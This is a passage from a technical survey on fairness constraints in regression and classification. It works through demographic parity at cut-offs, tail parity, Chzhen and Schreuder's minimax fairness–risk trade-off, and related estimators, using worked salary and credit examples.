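Suppose a bank has two equally large groups, a single cut-off of 0.6 and a grid with steps of 0.01, and the charge in one group is 0.005. Raising an applicant's score from 0.55 to 0.61 gives a weighted squared change of 0.5 × 0.06² = 0.0018, which is less than the charge, so the score is raised. For an applicant at 0.45, the change would be 0.0128, so the score stays the same. In this group, every score between 0.51 and 0.60 moves to 0.61, and no other score changes. The correction affects few people, but it crowds their scores just above the cut-off. Deza and colleagues found that such crowding made a constrained logistic model less fair on test data.

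To estimate the predictor, Charpentier and colleagues fit any regressor on labelled data and add a little noise to break ties. They then find the multipliers by minimising a convex function on N unlabelled people. The expected largest violation of the prescribed shares is at most

C (1/√N + K²/N),

where C depends on the groups and the smallest group's share. As with the barycentre method, the quality of the regressor does not enter. But the violation is sure to vanish only if K² grows more slowly than N, so a fine grid needs a large unlabelled sample. A coarse grid, on the other hand, can add up to a constant times A²/K to the risk.

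Charpentier and colleagues suggest K = N^(1/3) as a compromise. With a million unlabelled people, the grid has 100 values, 1/√N = 0.001 and K²/N = 0.01. The loss from using a grid and the fairness violation then both shrink like N^(−1/3), more slowly than the N^(−1/2) in the fairness bound for full parity. So although localized parity may lose less accuracy in the population, its proven fairness guarantee is weaker.

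The term K²/N is probably too pessimistic. It allows for people who are exactly tied between two grid values, and counts every pair of values. But with M cut-offs, each group has only M multipliers, so if scores are continuous, more than M exact ties in a group would be a coincidence. This may explain why the method worked in simulations that the theorem does not cover, which used 201 grid values and 4,000 people and so had K²/N of at least 10.

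The accuracy bound concerns a penalised risk, which adds to the squared error each violation multiplied by its population multiplier. The excess over the best predictor on the grid is at most

C′ (E|f̂ − f*| + 1/√N + u) + C″ M (1/√N + K²/N),

where u is the size of the noise and C′ and C″ are constants. The first part again depends on the regressor, while the second grows with the number of cut-offs. Because the multipliers are bounded, a small penalised risk together with small violations also implies a small excess squared error.

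In the simulations and on the crime data, requiring parity at a few cut-offs reduced the gaps there and usually raised the error less than full parity did. Forcing one group to match the other's quartiles could raise the error substantially when the two groups were far apart. Charpentier and colleagues warn that a poor choice of cut-offs can hide disparities elsewhere in the distribution, and recommend testing how the results change with other cut-offs.

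*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) avoids the grid by requiring parity only above a threshold. For instance, a hospital may care about equal treatment mainly among patients with a high predicted risk. The user chooses the threshold and the share p of each group that should lie at or below it. People ranked above p in their group get the average of the groups' quantiles, as under full parity, but never less than the threshold. Everyone else keeps their own prediction, capped at the threshold.

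Take N(0, 1) and N(2, 1) again, with equal groups and parity for the top 10%. The threshold is the average of the groups' 90% quantiles, 2.28. In group 0, the top 10% move up by 1 and the rest stay the same. In group 1, the top 10% move down by 1, and the next 29% drop to exactly 2.28. The risk is about 0.14, compared with 1 for full parity.

If the user sets the threshold above 2.28, for example at 3, no best predictor exists. Some people in the top 10% must score above 3 but as close to it as possible, and there is no smallest number above 3. Le Nhat and colleagues solve this by placing them a small margin ξ above the threshold, which adds a term of order ξ to the risk. Their estimator uses the same noise and the same split of the unlabelled sample as the barycentre method.

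## The minimax trade-off between fairness and risk in regression

Requiring parity only at chosen scores is one way to limit the added risk of full demographic parity. Chzhen and Schreuder instead constrain the whole distribution of predictions but remove only part of the unfairness. They derive the best predictor under this constraint, a formula for its added risk, and a lower bound on the risk of any estimator that satisfies the fairness requirement.

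### Keeping a fraction of the unfairness

Their measure of unfairness is the spread of the groups' prediction distributions around their barycentre. If νₛ(f) is the distribution of the predictions of f in group s, then

U(f) = min over ν of Σ wₛ W₂²(νₛ(f), ν).

The weights wₛ sum to 1 and usually equal the groups' population shares. Risk uses the same weights, so R(f) = Σ wₛ E[(f − f*)² | S = s]. A predictor f satisfies the constraint at relative improvement level α if

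U(f) ≤ α U(f*).

It then keeps at most a fraction α of the unfairness of the regression function f*. Setting α = 0 gives demographic parity, and α = 1 allows as much unfairness as f* has.

By the barycentre theorem, the best exactly fair predictor g* has a risk of exactly U(f*), so risk and unfairness are on the same scale. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that the best predictor at level α is a mixture of the two extremes,

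f_α = √α f* + (1 − √α) g*,

provided that no single value of f* has positive probability in any group. Every prediction moves the same fraction of the way from f* to g*. The change is (1 − √α)(g* − f*), and squaring and averaging it gives

R(f_α) = (1 − √α)² R(g*) = (1 − √α)² U(f*).

The square root appears because the unfairness U is a squared distance. Multiplying the gap between the groups by √α at every rank therefore multiplies U by α.

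In the earlier salary example, a woman and a man of equal rank have market salaries of $40,000 and $50,000, and the fair salary for both is $48,000. The table shows what happens to these two people at different levels.

| α | Remaining gap at each rank | Risk, as a share of U(f*) | Woman's salary | Man's salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 81% | $47,200 | $48,200 |
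| 0.1 | 32% | 47% | $45,470 | $48,632 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25% | $44,000 | $49,000 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 8.6% | $42,343 | $49,414 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | $40,000 | $50,000 |

Halving the unfairness adds only 8.6% as much risk as full parity does, and keeping 1% of the unfairness adds 19% less risk than full parity. Chzhen and Schreuder emphasise how little risk partial fairness adds under this formula. The increase is small partly because risk and unfairness are measured as squared distances. At α = 0.5, the pay gap is still $7,071 of the original $10,000. An employer who wants to halve the gap in dollars needs α = 0.25, which adds a quarter as much risk as full parity. Chzhen and Schreuder also extend the theory to other powers of the error. If both risk and unfairness are average absolute distances, the best predictor at level α adds a fraction 1 − α of the risk that full parity adds, so halving the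 unfairness adds half as much risk.

With two groups, the W₂ cap of Wang and colleagues gives a predictor of the same form, and a cap at half the original distance corresponds to α = 0.25. In one of their simulations with random forests, this cap removed almost half of the gap on test data and raised squared error by about a quarter as much as full parity did, as the formula predicts.

The formula fit less well when they predicted the incomes of White and non-White adults in California. It implies that a cap at 48% of the original distance avoids 73% of the loss in accuracy from full parity, but the cap avoided only 61%. About a tenth of the loss seems to have been unrelated to fairness. It appeared as soon as the program adjusted any predictions, because the program then replaced everyone's exact rank with an estimated one. Even full parity lowered R², the share of the variation in log income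 that the model explains, only from 0.582 to 0.574.

### The geometric lemma

The proof rests on a general lemma about distances. Suppose points a₁, …, a_K in a space with distance d have weights w₁, …, w_K and barycentre C. Their spread is D² = Σ wₛ d²(aₛ, C). Moving each point a fraction 1 − √α of the way along a shortest path towards C reduces the spread to αD². By the lemma, no other way of reducing the spread to αD² moves the points less, measured by the weighted sum of squared distances moved.

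To see why, take any other new positions b₁, …, b_K with barycentre C′ and a spread of at most αD². Since C minimises the weighted squared distance to the original points, measuring from C′ instead can't give less than D. The triangle inequality then gives

D ≤ √(Σ wₛ d²(aₛ, C′)) ≤ √(Σ wₛ d²(aₛ, bₛ)) + √(Σ wₛ d²(bₛ, C′)) ≤ √(Σ wₛ d²(aₛ, bₛ)) + √α D.

The first term on the right is therefore at least (1 − √α)D, and the direct route attains this bound. For example, two equally weighted points at 0 and 2 give C = 1 and D = 1. With α = 0.25, the points move to 0.5 and 1.5, and the remaining spread and the risk are both 0.25.

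In the application, each point is a group's distribution of predictions and d is W₂. The lemma gives the best distributions, and f_α reaches them with as little change as possible because, like g*, it preserves the order within each group. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses the same lemma for causal fairness constraints.

### The Pareto frontier and penalties

The lemma also implies that every predictor f satisfies

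√R(f) + √U(f) ≥ √U(f*),

with equality for the mixtures f_α. These mixtures therefore form the Pareto frontier, the set of predictors that nobody can improve in risk without making them less fair, or the reverse. In the earlier example with two equally large groups whose predictions follow N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), U(f*) is 1. No predictor for this population can have both a risk and an unfairness below 0.25. To draw the whole frontier for a new problem, a user needs to estimate only one number, U(f*).

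Many programs add a penalty for unfairness instead of imposing a cap. They minimise R(f) + λU(f) for some λ chosen by the user. On the frontier, with x = √α, this sum equals U(f*) times (1 − x)² + λx², which is smallest at x = 1/(1 + λ). A penalty λ therefore corresponds to

α = (1 + λ)⁻².

With λ = 1 the predictor keeps a quarter of the unfairness, and with λ = 9 it keeps 1%. A λ of about 0.41 halves the unfairness, but no finite penalty gives exact parity. The conversion assumes that the program optimizes over all functions of the features and S. With a simpler class of functions, the same λ may leave a different share of the unfairness.

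### Who moves towards whom

The weights wₛ determine the common point toward which the groups' predictions move. Suppose 80% of workers are men and the pay gap is $10,000 at every rank. Chzhen and Schreuder discuss three natural choices: weights proportional to group size, equal weights, and weights inversely proportional to group size. Under full parity, these choices affect the two people in the salary example and the whole workforce as follows.

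| Weights | Weight of women | Salary for both people | Change in payroll per worker | Average squared change per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 0.2 | $48,000 | $0 | 16 million |
| Equal | 0.5 | $45,000 | −$3,000 | 25 million |
| Inverse to size | 0.8 | $42,000 | −$6,000 | 52 million |

Proportional weights move the minority's predictions most of the way to the majority's, while inverse weights move the majority's most of the way to the minority's. Partial fairness shrinks both shifts by the same factor. The weighted average of the predictions is the same at every level α, but it equals the actual payroll only if the weights match the groups' shares of the workforce.

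The trade-off formula can hide the effect of the choice of weights, because it uses the same weights for risk and unfairness. U(f*) is 16 million with either proportional or inverse weights, but the average squared change across actual workers is more than three times as large with inverse weights. The choice depends on who should bear the adjustment, and Chzhen and Schreuder leave that decision to people who know the application.

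Proportional weights also have the drawback of changing small groups' predictions most. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues with groups of 20%, 30% and 50%, a cap at half the original distance produced a root-mean-square change in predictions of 1.58 for the smallest group and 0.54 for the largest. The smallest group's predictions rose because they had been the lowest, but the same weights would lower the predictions of a small group that started with the highest.

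### Squared distances and approval rates

The reduction for regression uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which compares approval rates at every cut-off. Another common choice is the total variation distance, the largest gap in probability over all sets of predictions. It is never smaller than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, and it can be large even when the differences are trivial. Suppose men's scores are spread evenly over the 100 values 0.500, 0.502, 0.504 and so on, and women's over 0.501, 0.503, 0.505 and so on. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because no score occurs in both groups, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.01 and W₂ is 0.001.

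Chzhen and Schreuder object to both alternatives, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and total variation distances, because they don't depend on scale. If an employer multiplies every predicted salary by ten, the pay gap grows tenfold and U grows by a factor of 100, but both distances stay the same. The objection is persuasive when the prediction is the outcome people care about, such as a salary. It is weaker for a credit score, since multiplying the scores and the cut-off by ten changes no decisions. Changing units, for example from dollars to cents, doesn't affect the constraint at level α, because U(f) and U(f*) grow by the same factor.

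The better argument for U is that it shares the geometry of squared error, which gives a simple formula for the increase in risk from requiring fairness. Chzhen and Schreuder know of no comparable formula for the other two measures.

A small U also limits the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between each group's prediction distribution and the overall one, but the bound is weak. If predictions have bounded density, the sum of these distances over groups is at most a constant times U to the power 1/4. For two equally sized groups with unit-variance normal predictions that differ only in their averages, this bound is below 0.1 only when U is below about 6 × 10⁻⁷, but the sum itself is below 0.1 whenever U is below about 0.016.

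The two kinds of measure can also lead to very different decisions. In the example of N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), Le Nhat and colleagues' method imposes parity only on the top 10% of each group, at a risk of about 0.14. At the same risk, relative improvement can reach α = 0.39, which brings the averages from 0 and 2 to about 0.37 and 1.63. With a cut-off of 2.28, it would still accept about 3% of the first group and 26% of the second, compared with 1% and 39% without any correction and 10% of each group with tail parity. A user who knows the cut-off in advance should therefore be wary of a measure that averages over all ranks.

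### A lower bound for every valid estimator

So far we have assumed that the population is known. With only a sample, the statistician has to estimate f* and also meet the fairness requirement without knowing U(f*). Chzhen and Schreuder call an estimator f̂ valid if, for every population in a specified family, U(f̂) ≤ α U(f*) with probability at least 1 − δ. The requirement has to hold across the family because the statistician doesn't know which population produced the data. Validity restricts only unfairness, so a constant predictor is always valid and an accurate but unfair estimator is not.

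Let rₙ be the ordinary estimation error for the family. For every estimator, fair or unfair, some population in the family gives it a risk of at least rₙ with probability at least c. The theorem then states that for every valid estimator there is a population in which

risk ≥ max{ rₙ, (1 − √α)² U(f*) }

with probability at least the smaller of c and 1 − δ. The first term is the price of having only a sample, and the second is the price of fairness.

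The proof has two cases. First, suppose the family contains a population whose price of fairness is at least rₙ. In that population, a valid estimator satisfies the fairness limit with probability at least 1 − δ, and whenever it does, its risk is at least that of f_α, the best predictor within the limit. Second, suppose the price of fairness is below rₙ in every population. The maximum is then rₙ, and the ordinary lower bound applies because valid estimators are a subset of all estimators.

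The theorem is weaker than it looks for a family whose populations can be arbitrarily unfair. Unless α = 1, such a family always falls under the first case, so the bad population can be a very unfair one and the proof doesn't use estimation error. We can avoid this by applying the theorem only to populations with unfairness at most u. The worst-case risk is then at least the larger of (1 − √α)²u and the estimation error for this smaller family.

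Lower bounds in statistics usually shrink to zero as n grows, but this one doesn't, because its second term doesn't depend on n. Risk measures the distance from f*, which is unfair, so even someone who knew the population exactly would have to move that far away from it. Chzhen and Schreuder compare this with robust statistics, where the best possible error may level off at a value set by the share of corrupted data. The error can go to zero if it is measured against the best fair predictor instead, as in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*.

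### A linear model with group biases

To check that an estimator can reach the lower bound, Chzhen and Schreuder work through one model completely:

Y = ⟨X, β⟩ + b_S + noise.

The p features X are normal with mean zero and have the same distribution in each of K groups, and the noise is normal with variance σ². In a salary model, experience and education would affect pay equally in every group, but each group would also receive its own fixed amount bₛ. The groups' predictions are then normal with equal variances and different averages, so U(f*) is the weighted variance of the bₛ. It equals 0.25 for two equally large groups with biases of 0 and 1. The best predictor at level α keeps the coefficients β and replaces each bₛ by √α bₛ + (1 − √α) b̄, where b̄ is the weighted average of the bₛ.

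This model excludes groups that differ in their features. *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions* (2025) studies a linear model in which the same unfairness measure reduces to ⟨μ, θ⟩², where θ contains the predictor's coefficients and μ describes how the groups' features differ. A predictor is then fair only if θ is orthogonal to μ, which reduces accuracy whenever the direction μ helps to predict the outcome.

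In the model with group biases, the estimator first computes β̂ and b̂ₛ by ordinary least squares, then moves the estimated biases b̂ₛ closer together, by an amount set by τ. The resulting unfairness is exactly τÛ, where Û is the weighted variance of the b̂ₛ, so the statistician can compute it without knowing anything more about the population.

The estimator needs τ to be smaller than α, even though τ = α seems the natural choice. With τ = α, its unfairness would be αÛ, while the limit is αU(f*). It would then exceed the limit whenever the estimated biases are more spread out than the true ones, which happens about half of the time and is too often for the guarantee to hold.

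With high probability, √Û differs from √U(f*) by at most a margin m of order σ√((p + K)/n). Chzhen and Schreuder's choice of τ is equivalent to

τ = α (1 − m/√Û)²,

or τ = 0 if √Û is no larger than m. The unfairness is then τÛ = α(√Û − m)². Since √Û − m is at most √U(f*) whenever the margin holds, the unfairness stays within αU(f*). In effect, the estimator replaces the unknown unfairness by a lower confidence limit.

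Suppose there are 10 features and 2 groups, with σ² = 1, Û = 0.25 and α = 0.5. If m is √(12/n), then τ is 0.25 for 560 people and 0.43 for 10,000. The theorem uses larger constants: for a failure probability of 5%, its m is about √(593/n), and it requires about 2,700 people. At that size τ is only 0.002, so a user willing to keep half of the unfairness gets almost exact parity. With 10,000 people τ is still only 0.13, and with 100,000 it is 0.36.

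### Matching bounds

With the same high probability, the estimator is within the fairness limit and satisfies

√risk ≤ 2(1 + √α) m + (1 − √α) √U(f*).

The proof adds two distances. The least-squares estimate of the regression function is within m of f*, and moving the biases closer together shifts it by a further (1 − √τ)√Û. Replacing τ and Û with α and U(f*) adds a few more multiples of m.

For the lower bound, Chzhen and Schreuder show that no estimator in this model can have a risk of smaller order than σ²(p + K)/n for every population. They construct a collection of possible parameters whose number grows exponentially with p + K. The parameters are far enough apart that no predictor is accurate for two of them, but so close that n observations can't reliably distinguish them. Together with the general theorem, this gives a minimax risk of order

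max{ σ²(p + K)/n, (1 − √α)² U(f*) }.

In the example with 10 features, 2 groups and α = 0.5, the first term, estimation error, is 12/n, and the second, the risk from the fairness constraint, is 0.0858 × 0.25 = 0.0214. They are equal at about n = 560. With fewer people, estimation error is the larger term and more data helps a great deal, but with many more, nearly all of the risk comes from the fairness constraint. The terms are equal at 48 people under full parity and at about 18,000 when α = 0.9.

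These sample sizes are rough because the bounds match only up to constants, which are far apart. Even without the terms for the confidence level, the estimation part of the upper bound is more than 100,000 times that of the lower bound at α = 0.5. The fairness parts are identical, so the bounds are informative when n is very large, but they give little information about the actual risk in small samples.

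Unlike the guarantees for the reductions, these bounds depend on the total sample size and not on the size of the smallest group, because both risk and unfairness weight each group by its share of the sample. If a group makes up 1% of the sample and its bias differs from everyone else's by 1, it adds only about 0.01 to U. The estimator can therefore satisfy its guarantee even if it estimates that group's bias badly.

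Choosing τ also requires σ, the standard deviation of the noise. If the assumed value is too small, the margin is too narrow and the fairness guarantee can fail. The theorem still holds if an upper bound replaces σ, but the predictions are then fairer than the user asked for. With 10,000 people and the simple margin, overestimating σ by a factor of two lowers τ from 0.43 to 0.37 and raises the price of fairness by about 30%. Chzhen and Schreuder leave open what to do when nothing is known about σ in advance. In this model, an upper confidence bound computed from the least-squares residuals should work if there are many more people than features.

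### Simulations

Chzhen and Schreuder simulated this model with 10 features, 5 groups, 500 people and σ = 1, and repeated each setting 50 times. They set U(f*) to 25, 4 or 0.25. The groups either had 100 members each or had 5, 45, 100, 100 and 250 members. They compared the cautious τ with the naive choice τ = α.

The naive estimator exceeded the permitted unfairness in almost half of the runs. At U(f*) = 0.25, its average unfairness was also above the limit, because noise in the estimated biases adds to their spread. The cautious estimator consistently stayed within the limit but had a higher risk, by an amount that depends on how large the unfairness is relative to the noise. At α = 0.5, the formula gives a τ of about 0.47 when U(f*) is 25, but only about 0.21 when it is 0.25.

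In these simulations, Chzhen and Schreuder replaced the theorem's margin with σ√((p + K)/n) because the original was too pessimistic. The results support aiming low, but the theorem doesn't cover the margin used here. Unequal group sizes made the results more variable but otherwise had little effect, as the theory predicts.

Wang and colleagues use real data to illustrate why some margin is necessary. They divided the Californian sample into White, Black and Asian adults and adjusted the predictions to satisfy exact parity on one set of 51,855 people. On another set of the same size, the largest distance between two groups was still 0.082, down from 0.279 without adjustment. The largest distance was always between Black and Asian adults, so an audit that compared each minority only with White adults, who made up about three quarters of the sample, would not have detected it.

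### Post-processing any regressor

The linear estimator depends heavily on its model, so Chzhen and Schreuder also propose a general method. It takes any trained regressor f, estimates its exactly fair version ĝ from unlabelled data, and predicts √α f + (1 − √α) ĝ. A user can change α without retraining f.

The fair version closely follows the barycentre estimator but makes the ranks random. Suppose the half of the unlabelled sample that determines ranks contains four women, and a new woman's prediction exceeds two of theirs. She is third of the five women, so the method draws her rank uniformly at random between 0.4 and 0.6. Over all samples, she is equally likely to hold any of the five positions, so her rank is exactly uniform between 0 and 1. The same holds in every group, so ĝ satisfies demographic parity exactly, for any population, any regressor and any sample size.

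The earlier estimator had only an approximate guarantee of this kind. But the new guarantee holds on average over the random draw of the unlabelled people, so predictions based on a particular sample may favour one group. For α above zero, the method also keeps a share of the unfairness of the trained regressor f rather than that of the true regression function f*. If f is less fair than f*, the mixture's unfairness can exceed the limit αU(f*).

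For accuracy, the density of f* in each group must lie between two positive constants, as in the theorem for the earlier estimator. The average absolute distance between ĝ and g* is then at most a constant times

E|f − f*| + Σ wₛ Nₛ^(−1/2) + the size of the added noise,

where Nₛ is the number of people in each half of group s's unlabelled sample. For squared error the bound is worse. It contains either the square root of the average absolute error of f or its largest error over all feature values. An average error of 0.01 becomes 0.1 under the square root. Chzhen and Schreuder therefore leave open whether this method is minimax optimal.

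They tested it on the crime data with random forests and nearest neighbours, using half of the records for training, 30% as the unlabelled sample and 20% for testing, and gave the groups equal weights. For the linear estimator, they first subtracted each group's average from its features. Averaged over 100 random splits, the post-processed random forest had the best trade-off between error and unfairness at every level. The linear estimator did reasonably well, and beat post-processed nearest neighbours at moderately low α. But it couldn't reach very low unfairness, because it only shifts each group's predictions and leaves the shapes of their distributions different.

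Chzhen and Schreuder also checked whether the random ranks disturbed two properties of f_α. The randomised method approximately preserved the order of predictions within each group, and the average prediction stayed stable across all values of α, with a standard deviation of at most 5% over 100 repetitions. In these experiments they computed unfairness from absolute rather than squared distances, so the measured curves do not directly test the formula (1 − √α)² U(f*).

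## How much extra data fairness costs

The lower bound of Chzhen and Schreuder includes error that comes from requiring fairness and that no amount of data can remove. Fairness might also increase the amount of data needed, because the best fair predictor may be harder to learn than the regression function. For example, if 10,000 records are enough to learn the regression function to a given accuracy, learning the fair predictor to the same accuracy might take 20,000.

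### Three ways to measure the error

Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and at some rank the regression function f* predicts salaries of $40,000 for a woman and $50,000 for a man. The best fair predictor then gives both $45,000. An employer who learns the fair predictor from a sample will miss this figure by, say, $1,000. With 100 times as much data, the error would typically shrink to $100. The table gives salaries in thousands of dollars and average squared distances in the same unit.

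| Predictor | Woman | Man | Squared distance from f* | Squared distance from the fair optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression function | 40 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Best fair predictor | 45 | 45 | 25 | 0 |
| Fair predictor from a small sample | 46 | 46 | 26 | 1 |
| Fair predictor from 100 times the data | 45.1 | 45.1 | 25.01 | 0.01 |

Chzhen and Schreuder measure a predictor's error as its distance from f*, the best predictor without a fairness constraint. In this example, a hundredfold increase in data lowers the fair predictor's error by only 4%, and no amount of data can bring it below 25. But its distance from the best fair predictor falls by 99%, as an ordinary predictor's error would, so fairness requires no extra data here.

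For yes-or-no decisions, Zeng and colleagues use the excess risk over the best fair rule plus a charge for disparity. With two groups and a cap ε on the difference in approval rates, this fairness-aware excess risk of a rule h is

P(h ≠ Y) − P(h_ε ≠ Y) + t* (disparity of h − ε),

where h_ε is the most accurate rule within the cap. The number t* also determines the cut-offs of h_ε on η. They are 1/2 + t*/(2p₁) and 1/2 − t*/(2p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' population shares. If the best unconstrained rule already respects the cap, t* is zero.

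The calculation is easy for one of their simulated populations, which has two equally large groups and two features, x₁ and x₂, both uniform between −1 and 1. With v = x₁(1 − |x₂|), η is 0.6 + 0.4v in group 1 and 0.4 + 0.4v in group 0. The best unconstrained rule errs 36.4% of the time and has a disparity of 0.597. Exact parity moves the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 in group 1 and to 0.4 in group 0, so t* is 0.1, and the error rises to 40%. The unconstrained rule therefore has a plain excess risk of 0.364 − 0.400 = −0.036, but its fairness-aware excess risk is −0.036 + 0.1 × 0.597 = 0.024.

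Fairness-aware excess risk is never negative, but it can be zero for an unfair rule. In the earlier example where the features reveal exactly who will repay, the perfect rule has a plain excess risk of −0.15 and a disparity of 0.3. In that example t* is 0.5, so the rule's fairness-aware excess risk is −0.15 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0. A low fairness-aware excess risk therefore doesn't prove that a rule is fair, and Zeng and colleagues need a separate theorem to show fairness.

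### Learning η and learning the cut-offs

The lower bound covers all populations that meet three conditions. First, η must be smooth to some degree r. For r = 1, this means its slope is bounded. For larger r, η has more derivatives, and its Taylor polynomial at any point is off by at most a constant times z^r at distance z from that point. Second, each group's features must have a density between two positive constants on a bounded region without thin spikes.

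The third condition, the margin condition, limits how many people are close to the cut-offs. The share of people whose η lies within u of their group's cut-off must be at most of order u^γ, so a large γ means that few people are close. Where the bank has to estimate the cut-offs, the share must also be at least of that order. (The published definition gives this lower limit as u^(1/γ). For γ above 1, no population could then meet both limits, and the published rates match u^γ, so this appears to be a misprint.)

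With d features, every learning rule has an expected fairness-aware excess risk, on some population that meets the conditions, of at least

C [ n^(−(γ+1)r/(2r+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)) ].

The theorem also assumes that γr is at most d. The sum has the same order as the larger of its two terms.

The first term comes from estimating η and is the minimax rate for ordinary classification under these conditions. In general, no method can estimate η with an error of smaller order than n^(−r/(2r+d)). An error of size e changes decisions only for people within about e of a cut-off, who make up a share of order e^γ. Each wrong decision adds at most order e to the risk, so the total is of order e^(γ+1).

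The second term comes from estimating the cut-offs. Even a bank that knew η exactly would have to estimate approval rates from its sample, with an error of order 1/√n. Moving the cut-offs by e changes the approval rates by order e^γ, so the bank cannot detect errors in the cut-offs smaller than about n^(−1/(2γ)). Raising this to the power γ + 1 gives the second term.

Fairness slows the rate only if the second term is the larger one, which happens when

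γ > 1 + d/(2r).

With ten features and an η of bounded slope, γ must exceed 6.

| γ | Error from η | Error from the cut-offs | Effect of fairness on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/6) | n^(−1) | none |
| 6 | n^(−7/12) | n^(−7/12) | none |
| 8 | n^(−3/4) | n^(−9/16) | slower |

At γ = 8, reducing the error by a factor of ten takes about 22 times as much data without the constraint and 60 times as much with it.

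Such a large γ is unusual. If η has bounded slope and crosses a group's cut-off inside the region that contains the group's features, it stays within u of the cut-off over a band whose width and share of people are both at least proportional to u. In this ordinary case, γ cannot exceed 1, so fairness leaves the rate unchanged for any number of features. For γ to exceed 6, η would have to approach the cut-offs only at isolated points, for example at a peak that just touches one of them. The exponent of the second term equals 1/2 + 1/(2γ), so fairness can slow the rate only if it was already faster than 1/√n.

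To prove that the second term is unavoidable, Zeng and colleagues construct two populations that are almost identical but have different best cut-offs. For instance, the approval rates at a given cut-off could differ by 0.01 between the populations, which a sample of 10,000 applicants cannot reliably detect. If we ignore constants, the best cut-offs then differ by 0.01 when γ = 1 and by 0.1 when γ = 2. A learning rule gets nearly the same data in both cases, so it must choose poor cut-offs for at least one of the populations. Statisticians call this Le Cam's method. For the first term, they use a large family of populations in which η is slightly higher or lower in each of many small regions.

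The second term disappears if the unconstrained rule already meets the cap, because both cut-offs are 1/2 and the bank has no cut-off to estimate. It also disappears if many applicants have an η exactly at the cut-off. Suppose 30% of women have an η of exactly 0.45, and the difference in approval rates between men and women is 0.20 when the women's cut-off is just above 0.45 and −0.10 when it is just below. For a cap of 0.05, the best cut-off is exactly 0.45, and a jump this large is easy to find in a sample.

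### An algorithm that reaches the bound

Zeng and colleagues match the lower bound with an algorithm called FairBayes-DDP+. It first estimates η separately in each group by fitting local polynomials to the labels of nearby people, giving the nearest the most weight. It then searches for the value of t at which the measured disparity falls to the cap.

To find jumps, the algorithm repeats the search with a slightly higher and a slightly lower cap. With the experiments' settings, for 10,000 people, it would change the cap by 0.045 and check whether t moves by less than 0.011. If t moves less than that when the cap is raised, the disparity must fall steeply there, so the algorithm treats the point as a jump and uses the t from the higher cap. Otherwise it makes the same check with the lower cap. If neither check finds a jump, it keeps the original t.

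Ties cause a further problem because people with the same true η get slightly different estimates, which scatter on both sides of the cut-off. The algorithm therefore treats everyone within a small offset of the cut-off as tied, and approves them with a probability that brings the measured disparity to the cap. A larger offset makes a violation less likely, but the excess risk falls more slowly as the sample grows. Once the sample is large enough, suitable offsets ensure, with any chosen probability below 1, that the disparity exceeds the cap by at most order 1/√n.

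In the simulated population, under exact parity, the average fairness-aware excess risk fell from 0.041 with 100 training examples to 0.018 with 400 and 0.002 with 12,800. With 400 examples, the learned rule did better on this measure than the unconstrained rule based on the true η, which had an excess risk of 0.024. The decline was somewhat faster than the theoretical rate of about n^(−1/2), which comes entirely from estimating η. The average disparity fell from 0.066 to 0.010. The 0.010 figure is hard to reconcile with the stated test set of 1,000 people, because even an exactly fair rule would show an average gap of about 0.025 by chance in a test set of that size.

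On the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute and only age, years of education and weekly hours as features, FairBayes-DDP+ with a disparity cap of 0.10 gave a disparity of 0.096 and an accuracy of 0.805. A cap of 0 gave a disparity of 0.008 and an accuracy of 0.791. These are averages over 1,000 repetitions according to the table of results, but over 50 according to the description of the experiment. Zeng and colleagues attribute the variation between runs to random batches in training, so the standard deviation of 0.003 in the disparity does not measure how much the disparity would vary between samples. At a cap of 0, two other post-processing methods did equally well, with accuracies of 0.790 and disparities of 0.008 and 0.007. The main advantage of FairBayes-DDP+ is therefore its proof of optimality.

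### A linear model with different rates of pay

For regression, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2022), in *Demographic Parity Constrained Minimax Optimal Regression under Linear Model*, measure the error from the fair optimum. Their model is

Y = ⟨βₛ, X⟩ + noise,

where the features in group s are normal around the group's own average μₛ and have the same spread in every group. In Chzhen and Schreuder's linear model, the groups differ only by a fixed amount of pay. Here they can also differ in how much each feature counts, such as the hourly wage, and in the features themselves, such as average working hours.

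The barycentre formula then has a simple form. If ‖βₛ‖ is the length of the coefficient vector and b̄ = Σ pᵣ‖βᵣ‖ is the average length, the best fair predictor is

g*(x, s) = b̄ ⟨βₛ/‖βₛ‖, x − μₛ⟩ + Σ pᵣ⟨βᵣ, μᵣ⟩.

Suppose the groups are equally large, men work an average of 40 hours a week at $30 an hour, and women work an average of 35 hours at $20. Average weekly pay is then $1,200 for men and $700 for women. The fair predictor gives both groups an average of $950, then adds $25 for each hour a person works above their own group's average and subtracts $25 for each hour below it. It therefore predicts $1,075 for a woman who works 40 hours and $950 for a man who works the same hours.

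Fukuchi and Sakuma prove that, with d features, M groups and noise variance σ², the minimax squared distance from this predictor is of order

σ²B²dM/n.

Fitting a separate ordinary regression to each of the M groups gives an error of order σ²dM/n, so fairness doesn't change how the error depends on n, d or M. The extra error from fairness comes from the factor B², which must be at least as large as both the average over groups of (b̄/‖βₛ‖)² and the largest squared length.

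The average of (b̄/‖βₛ‖)² is 1 if all the lengths are equal, but it can be large if they differ. Suppose two groups of equal size have lengths of 1 and 0.1, so that b̄ is 0.55. The fair predictor then stretches the second group's predictions, and the errors in its estimated coefficients, by a factor of 5.5. The squared errors grow by a factor of about 30 in the second group and shrink to 0.3 of their size in the first, an average factor of 15.3. Learning the fair predictor would take about 15 times as much data as learning the regression function to the same accuracy, apart from constants that the theorem doesn't specify. An employer would face this problem if the recorded features hardly affected pay in one group.

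Differences in average features may not require extra data, because they don't appear in the lower bound. But the upper bound contains a limit on the size of the averages μₛ, so the question is still open.

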